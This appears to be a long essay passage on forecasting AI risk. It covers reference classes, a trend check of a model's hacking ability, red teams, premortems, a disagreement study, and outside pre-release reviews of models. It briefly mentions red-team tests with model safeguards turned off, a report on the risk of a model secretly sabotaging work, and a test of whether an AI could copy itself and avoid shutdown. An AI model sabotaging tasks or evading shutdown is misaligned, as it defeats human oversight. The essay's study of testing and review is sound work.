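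Unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory, AI might do some of the work of putting itself to use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of the necessary knowledge is not written down, and that trial and error is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop. This argument applies better to hospitals than to hacking, since attackers can use a new model immediately and may not care about its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Even if they are right about the median, there could still be a 5% chance of something much worse.

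Others put warnings about AI in the same reference class as earlier predictions of technological doom. Ben Landau-Taylor surveys these predictions in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later warnings concerned global fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources and nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sun. Landau-Taylor thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened after twenty or thirty years.

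The number of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. We could only be here to see predictions of extinction fail, as with the Earth's survival in the collider debate. Even without that problem, eight independent failures in a row would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 31%. Some of the predictions also haven't been properly tested. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, and smog and ozone loss became less dangerous partly because governments acted.

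Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction must be judged on its merits, and he has a better argument than the count. He says demand for such stories is so great that one can spread with a crucial step missing, usually the step from "possible" to "soon". If a fear would become popular whether or not it was justified, its popularity is almost no evidence either way. That is a reason to give little weight to how many people are frightened, but it doesn't affect whether a particular argument for the danger is sound.

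### Crying wolf

The common argument that people panicked about every new technology, including trains and electricity, relies on a reference class of all fears about anything new. That class contains many false alarms, but few of them have much in common with a warning about human extinction. Victorian doctors who thought rail travel might drive passengers mad, for example, were warning of a much smaller harm.

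Critics also say that people who worry about AI have already raised false alarms about particular models, such as GPT-2. Whether this discredits them depends on what they said. Someone who gave each of five models an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster should have expected a 77% chance of no disaster. Someone who gave each model a 90% chance was badly wrong. Many, like OpenAI's staff with GPT-2, gave no probability, and sceptics can fairly complain that such warnings can never be proved wrong. Repeated false alarms make the people who raise them less credible, but they don't show that there is no danger.

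People on both sides of the debate over AI risk cite Y2K, some as a panic over nothing and others as a disaster that engineers prevented. Some of the repairs were necessary and others were wasteful, so each side has evidence for its reading. Either way, Y2K is a poor match for AI, because engineers could find the fault, knew how to repair it and had a fixed deadline.

### Dangerous machines and cleverer animals

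Developers who write safety cases for AI borrow the practice from hazardous industries such as nuclear power, treating AI as another complicated technology that people can learn to run safely. Hazardous industries have recorded accident rates, but these vary enormously. NASA lost two of 135 Shuttle flights, while commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

It is also unclear what the AI equivalent of a flight would be. If it is a conversation, and people have a billion a day, aviation's accident rate would mean 100 serious accidents every day. If it is the release of a major new model, and companies release ten a year, the same rate would mean one serious accident in a million years.

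Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers corrected the faults, which nobody could do after a catastrophe with no survivors. Supporters of the comparison can answer that most AI failures will be small enough to learn from, but those lessons would help prevent large failures only if they have the same causes as the small ones. The accident record may be more useful as a guide to what to look for, such as a single fault that disables several safeguards at once.

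The most alarming comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas are much stronger than people but their survival now depends on what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject viewing AI as a separate species and regard it as a tool people can keep under control. AI systems did not evolve to compete for food or territory, and people decide how to train them and whether to run them. Those who favour the comparison reply that a conflict requires only incompatible goals, however they arose, and that companies are building AI agents to pursue goals.

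The two sides are now arguing about whether AI will become an independent agent that people can't control. We need at least a provisional answer to that question before we can say whether AI belongs with electricity or with the ancestors of human beings, but the comparison was supposed to help us answer it.

Averaging over these classes makes even less sense than it did for the tunnel, because they mostly concern different questions. The history of electricity is evidence about how quickly AI will spread, that of aviation about how often it will fail, and that of the gorillas about how bad the worst outcome could be. Even if every class gave a probability of catastrophe, the result could depend on how we averaged them. Suppose three classes implied 0.01%, 1% and 30%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, and nearly all of that comes from the highest figure. Their geometric mean, which is based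 on the average of their logarithms, is about 0.7%.

### A respectable name for an analogy

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, once heard someone say that people must use the outside view to understand the arrival of AGI because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if AGI had arrived many times before.

*Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists things other than using a reference class that people have called the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One model of AI timelines appears on both this list and the essay's list of inside views. The essay's rough guess is that only about a fifth of the uses of the term involved a reference class.

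Kokotajlo thinks all these methods have their place, but he objects that people were using the good reputation of reference class forecasting to justify methods without the same evidence behind them. The evidence for reference class forecasting comes from cases like the 172 roads, and it doesn't support a hunch that AI sounds too strange to be dangerous. He suggests that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using, calling it an analogy if they have only a few cases or the similarities are weak.

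By that standard, the comparisons with electricity and gorillas are analogies rather than reference classes, and so is most of what people say about Y2K. Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples of general-purpose technologies fall well short of the 20 cases that the British consultants wanted for a tunnel. The list of failed apocalypses is longer, but the cases on it have little in common. Flyvbjerg warned in 2006 that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

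Using a more honest word doesn't show which analogy is right, and it might make people dismiss all of them too quickly. The analogy with electrification can't supply a percentage, but it is still a good reason to ask what factories, offices and hospitals would have to change before AI could transform them.

### Checking a claimed leap against the trend

Base rates are much more useful for narrow questions about things people have measured many times. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual participants could not beat an algorithm that simply continued current trends.

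In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. In June the research group Epoch AI checked the claim in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

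People had been arguing about the word "leap", and the comparison gave them a number and a margin of error instead. It also helped explain why some people had seen little difference between the two models. They had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models already scored near the maximum.

Most of the tests measured how well a model could exploit a weakness, often one that the testers had described to it. To assess how well models found new weaknesses, Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had recorded. In May the number was 3.6 times its 2025 level, but the organisations had also been searching harder, helped by a programme in which Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The number of flaws found for the same effort would be 1.2 times its earlier level if they had searched three times as hard, but only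 0.6 times if they had searched six times as hard. Epoch AI had no measure of effort, so it concluded that the improvement in finding flaws was unclear.

One test suggested that it might be small. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly already searched it for flaws with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that those searches had missed and reported four more that were not real.

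Forecasting from a trend still requires choosing which trend to use. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Mythos did not break the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a break. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" at a time when hacking ability was already improving rapidly. These judgments are compatible, because a model can be ahead of the trend over time and still be about as good as expected for its size. A company deciding how quickly to repair its software should care more about the trend over time, while someone predicting the abilities of a larger model may learn more from how ability changes with size.

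As companies deploy large numbers of similar AI agents, they could measure accident rates, such as how often per million tasks an agent deletes files it should have kept or sends private information to the wrong person. Someone planning a new deployment could then start from a base rate, as a road planner can with data on 172 past roads. Companies would have to agree on what counts as an accident and report their own, which many would rather not do.

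Forecasters need to be careful about what they infer from a low rate of serious harm, because near misses can look reassuring. Space Shuttle managers, for example, were reassured when flights with damaged seals returned safely.

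## Red teams, premortems and outside review

Accident data take years to accumulate, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. But an organisation can ask people to look for possible failures before they happen. It can appoint a red team, which attacks a plan, system or argument to find what its creators missed. It can also hold a premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. AI companies now also let outside experts test some of their models before release.

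### Attacking a system or an argument

People use "red team" for a team that attacks a system, for example by trying to break into a bank's network or get a dangerous answer out of an AI model. They also use it for a team that looks for steps in an argument that don't hold, as Adrian Kent did with the Brookhaven collider's safety report.

Attacking a system gives experts the feedback they usually lack on new risks. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe might not find out until someone misuses it years later, while a red team might expose the problem in an afternoon without causing harm. The polyoma experiments were a test of this kind for recombinant DNA. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a system is completely safe.

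Trying to refute an argument reduces the chance that it has an unnoticed flaw. That chance accounted for nearly all the risk in Ord and colleagues' example. Criticism can correct an exaggerated warning as easily as a false reassurance. John Quiggin, for example, criticized the case for spending so much on Y2K, and some of his objections were good. AI companies mostly ask red teams to look for danger, so the teams are less likely to discover that a particular fear was exaggerated.

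A company can do one of these jobs well and neglect the other. Its testers might spend months making sure that a model refuses dangerous biology questions, while nobody checks whether a lack of answers is what keeps novices from doing harm. The laboratory trial with 153 novices suggested that, in 2025, other obstacles were largely what held them back.

### When the attack fails

Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a red team attacks it and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on *d*, the chance that the team would have found the flaw if there was one:

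P(flaw, given that the team found nothing) = 0.5 × (1 − *d*) / (0.5 × (1 − *d*) + 0.5)

| Chance that the team would find a flaw (*d*) | Chance of a flaw after a failed attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

A failed attack by a team that would find only 30% of flaws barely changes the estimate. Companies seldom know what share of flaws their team would find. They could measure it by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds, but planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones nobody has thought of. Sending the same team back for a second attempt also adds less than an independent attempt would, because the team will probably miss the same things again.

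The value of *d* also changes as attackers improve. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), British government researchers built a simulated company network. They considered the likely threats, reviewed the design's security and deliberately left no way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test on this network, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The newer GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

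Someone who had tested the network with only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that it was secure, even though its weaknesses were already there. A failed attack shows only that a particular attacker did not get in with the tools and time available. A company that claims a system will still be safe next year also has to estimate how much attackers will improve.

A red team's successful attacks can make a risk look greater than it is. The AI Security Institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its results don't show what a member of the public could do with those models. Red teams also often have more skill, time and inside knowledge than a typical attacker, so treating their success rate as the rate of real harm would overstate the danger.

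### Dissent on request

An argument is properly tested only if someone is willing to attack it. Stanley Cohen recalled that people with contrary views at Asilomar had been afraid to speak. A group can address this by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against its favoured plan, whatever the advocate privately thinks of it.

Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, combined the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Schwenk also studied dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques had improved groups' performance compared with taking an expert's advice without any organised disagreement.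 That comparison shows only that some criticism is better than none.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether critics have to believe what they argue. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favoured a low amount and saw arguments that seemed to come from three others. In some groups one of them, person B, argued for a high amount. B's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were B's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and noted which were the participants' own.

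The devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion the group didn't know. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of these.

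Both sets of results can be right, since an assigned critic could be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. People may treat an assigned objection as a formality and feel that listening to it is enough. An organisation that wants real scrutiny should therefore look first for someone who already doubts the plan, though that person may be wrong. But these experiments counted thoughts and solutions, and didn't measure whether anyone's confidence became more accurate.

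### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem gives everyone on a team permission to criticise the plan. As Klein (2007) describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. The team members spend a few minutes writing down reasons on their own, then take turns reading them out, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. In one session, a man who had been silent through a long earlier meeting pointed out that a piece of military software would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

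In support of premortems, Klein writes that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many other advocates repeat this claim.

Collins's *The premortem* compares Klein's version of the finding with what Mitchell and her colleagues measured. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so their study doesn't support the word "correctly" in Klein's version. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could all be irrelevant.

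Collins describes two later experiments that tested the premortem, one by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins and the other by Gallop and Bischoff. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) and *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) report others.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Effect of the premortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veinott, Klein and Wiggins | 178 students | Assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu | Lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons |
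| Gallop and Bischoff | 101 managers and engineers | Find risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo | Produced more creative and plausible risks than brainstorming |
| Keysor and colleagues | 53 students | Assess a response to a university security breach | Lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task |
| Gandhi | 2,345 people, in four studies | Predict sports results, meet a health goal or solve anagrams | Lowered confidence, but didn't lead people to do more to improve their results |

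Most of these experiments measured confidence, and lower confidence is an improvement only if people had too much of it. Anyone who spends ten minutes explaining why a plan failed in an imagined future will probably trust it less, even if it is a good plan. The business case about the racing team had the same weakness, because caution was the right answer and any method that made people more cautious would have seemed to help.

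The torpedo experiment is more informative because its scenario came from a real project, so expert judges could check whether each team had identified the surprises that occurred in that project. Teams that held a premortem identified more of them. But each team had four to six members, so the experiment compared only about 20 teams.

A little evidence also comes from outside the classroom. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for three and the usual military method for the other three. When they used the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer.

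Gandhi also found that people who imagined failure tended to attribute the outcome to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more than people who imagined success did. Gandhi calls this a self-serving bias, though people predicting a basketball playoff have no control over its result. The tendency would matter more at an AI company, where staff could blame careless users and reckless competitors and leave the company's own mistakes unexamined.

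A premortem also relies on a participant thinking of the right risk. Plank did warn about fallout before Castle Bravo, and a premortem might have led others to take the warning more seriously, but it could not have supplied the measurements missing from the Mike test.

### A fleet that sank and a panel that overshot

Even when a red team finds a serious problem, its sponsors may not want to hear about it. In the summer of 2002 the American military held a war game called Millennium Challenge, at a cost of about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. Early in the game he launched a simulated surprise attack that sank 16 American ships. The organisers returned the ships to the game and restricted what his forces could do. Van Riper quit partway through in protest, and the military's own report later acknowledged that the organisers had ended up scripting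 an American victory.

There was a practical reason to restart the game. Thousands of real troops were taking part, and General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that accepting defeat at the start would have wasted the remaining days. A simulated sinking also doesn't prove that a real fleet would have sunk. The restrictions would do harm mainly if people took the scripted victory as evidence that the military's new methods worked, as Van Riper feared they would.

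A red team can also make a judgment worse. In 1976 the CIA, which critics accused of underestimating Soviet missile forces, let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, reassess its intelligence. The organisers chose members who already took a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about half that. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new system for detecting submarines, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. No second panel argued that estimates of the Soviet threat were too high.

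Both cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often red teams help. In 2016, RAND researchers reported that American intelligence agencies had done little to systematically test structured techniques such as devil's advocacy and red-team analysis. Intelligence reports that used these techniques tended to cover a wider range of outcomes, but they weren't necessarily more accurate.

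The evidence that red teams lead to better decisions is thin. A good test would be to assign red teams at random to some projects in a large group of similar ones, then compare what later went wrong in the projects with and without them. Software companies have enough similar projects to do this, but military planners mostly don't, and neither do people trying to prevent a catastrophe that would happen only once.

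### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

In an adversarial collaboration, people who hold opposing views work together to find out why they differ. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one between 22 people about the danger from AI. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

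The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

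A simple calculation shows why the gap is so hard to close. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is far more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't:

(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.0012 / 0.9988) ≈ 208

Evidence that was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't would raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 1.2%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower a concerned participant's estimate from 20% to about 2.4%. So people could respond sensibly to each new result and still disagree for years. At least one group must have misjudged the risk badly, but the collaboration couldn't show which.

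The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. This outcome is broader than the one in the question about 2100, but the answers suggest that many sceptics expected serious trouble from AI eventually and mainly doubted that it would come soon. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) also points to a disagreement over who has the burden of proof, which no test result can settle.

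The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they are not a representative sample of experts or forecasters. The exercise was still useful because it showed how little the two sides expected to learn by 2030, even from their best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later tried to find better questions by asking experts to draw diagrams that link near-term events to the long-run risk.

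### Review before release

Outside reviewers of AI companies do both kinds of red-team work. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would secretly sabotage the work people gave it, and METR reviewed the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with some of the reasoning. This is more useful than a simple endorsement because readers can see which parts of the argument another organisation would not rely on.

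SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of an OpenAI model. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, several versions of the model, including one without the usual biological safeguards. One version had its separate filters turned off to test whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. That version refused only 2.1% of one set of requests, although earlier models tested in this way had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request in the set. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests from the start.

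The review found a weakness, and OpenAI fixed it before release. The perfect score after the fix is less informative than the earlier poor score, because OpenAI already knew which behaviour SecureBio would check. New requests would better show whether the fix had worked in general or only on that test.

SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. Eighteen days was evidently enough time to find one problem, but probably not most of them. A reviewer who runs out of time will report finding no further problems, just as one who had looked everywhere would.

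OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Because a safety case is a written argument, critics can challenge each step, as physicists did with the collider arguments. Outsiders can only challenge the steps they are allowed to read, and a company has good reasons to keep some secret, such as when they contain details that would help an attacker.

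Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the companies will choose their auditors before it is clear what the auditors should check.

A company that picks and pays its own reviewers can avoid the harshest ones, and reviewers who hope for more work have a reason to soften their criticism. But organisations that exist to study a danger get attention and funding when they find it, and Team B showed that reviewers who all lean the same way can overstate a threat. To reduce both biases, a company could let an independent body choose reviewers from a list that includes people known to think the risk is exaggerated.

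Reviewers also need to know enough to judge the tests themselves. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for an earlier model, an outside reader admits lacking the time and biological expertise to assess OpenAI's choice of tests. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt about the tests applies even if Anthropic was right about this model.

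None of this guarantees that a reviewer can stop a release. SecureBio reported its findings to OpenAI, and OpenAI decided what to do about them. Managers at Morton Thiokol overruled the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. Giving reviewers a veto would prevent this, but it could also make them too cautious. As with managers and Y2K, people would blame a reviewer for approving a dangerous model but rarely for blocking a safe one. A weaker rule, requiring the company to publish any objection it overrules along with its reply, might avoid the worst of both problems.

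### Can anyone tell good safety work from bad?

Outside review also relies on the ability of competent people to recognise a good safety proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability in AI safety research by asking ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

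Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Discussion alone didn't improve this, since afterwards a researcher's preferences matched those of the pair they had not talked to 49% of the time. When researchers said they were strongly confident after a discussion, the figure was 68%. Strong confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but researchers reported it in only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

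Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other, on a scale of one to five. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that, even on these easy cases, another researcher would agree with the recorded answer only 77% of the time.

AI models did worse. The best of the 19 tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. If all 19 had been guessing independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one would score 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky. Several models also changed their answers noticeably when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

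These figures measure agreement, and the researchers' favourites might not have led to better research. A reader of *TASTE* also calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and thought this was too short for a considered opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) paid 24 human experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they designed any experiments, and the best AI model did better than the experts. The two results don't conflict, because designing an experiment is a different skill from judging someone else's proposal.

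Reviewers of a real safety case have days or weeks and can question the people who wrote it, so they may well agree with each other more often than the researchers in TASTE did. A company could test this cheaply by giving the same safety case to two teams of reviewers who don't talk to each other, and publishing both reports.
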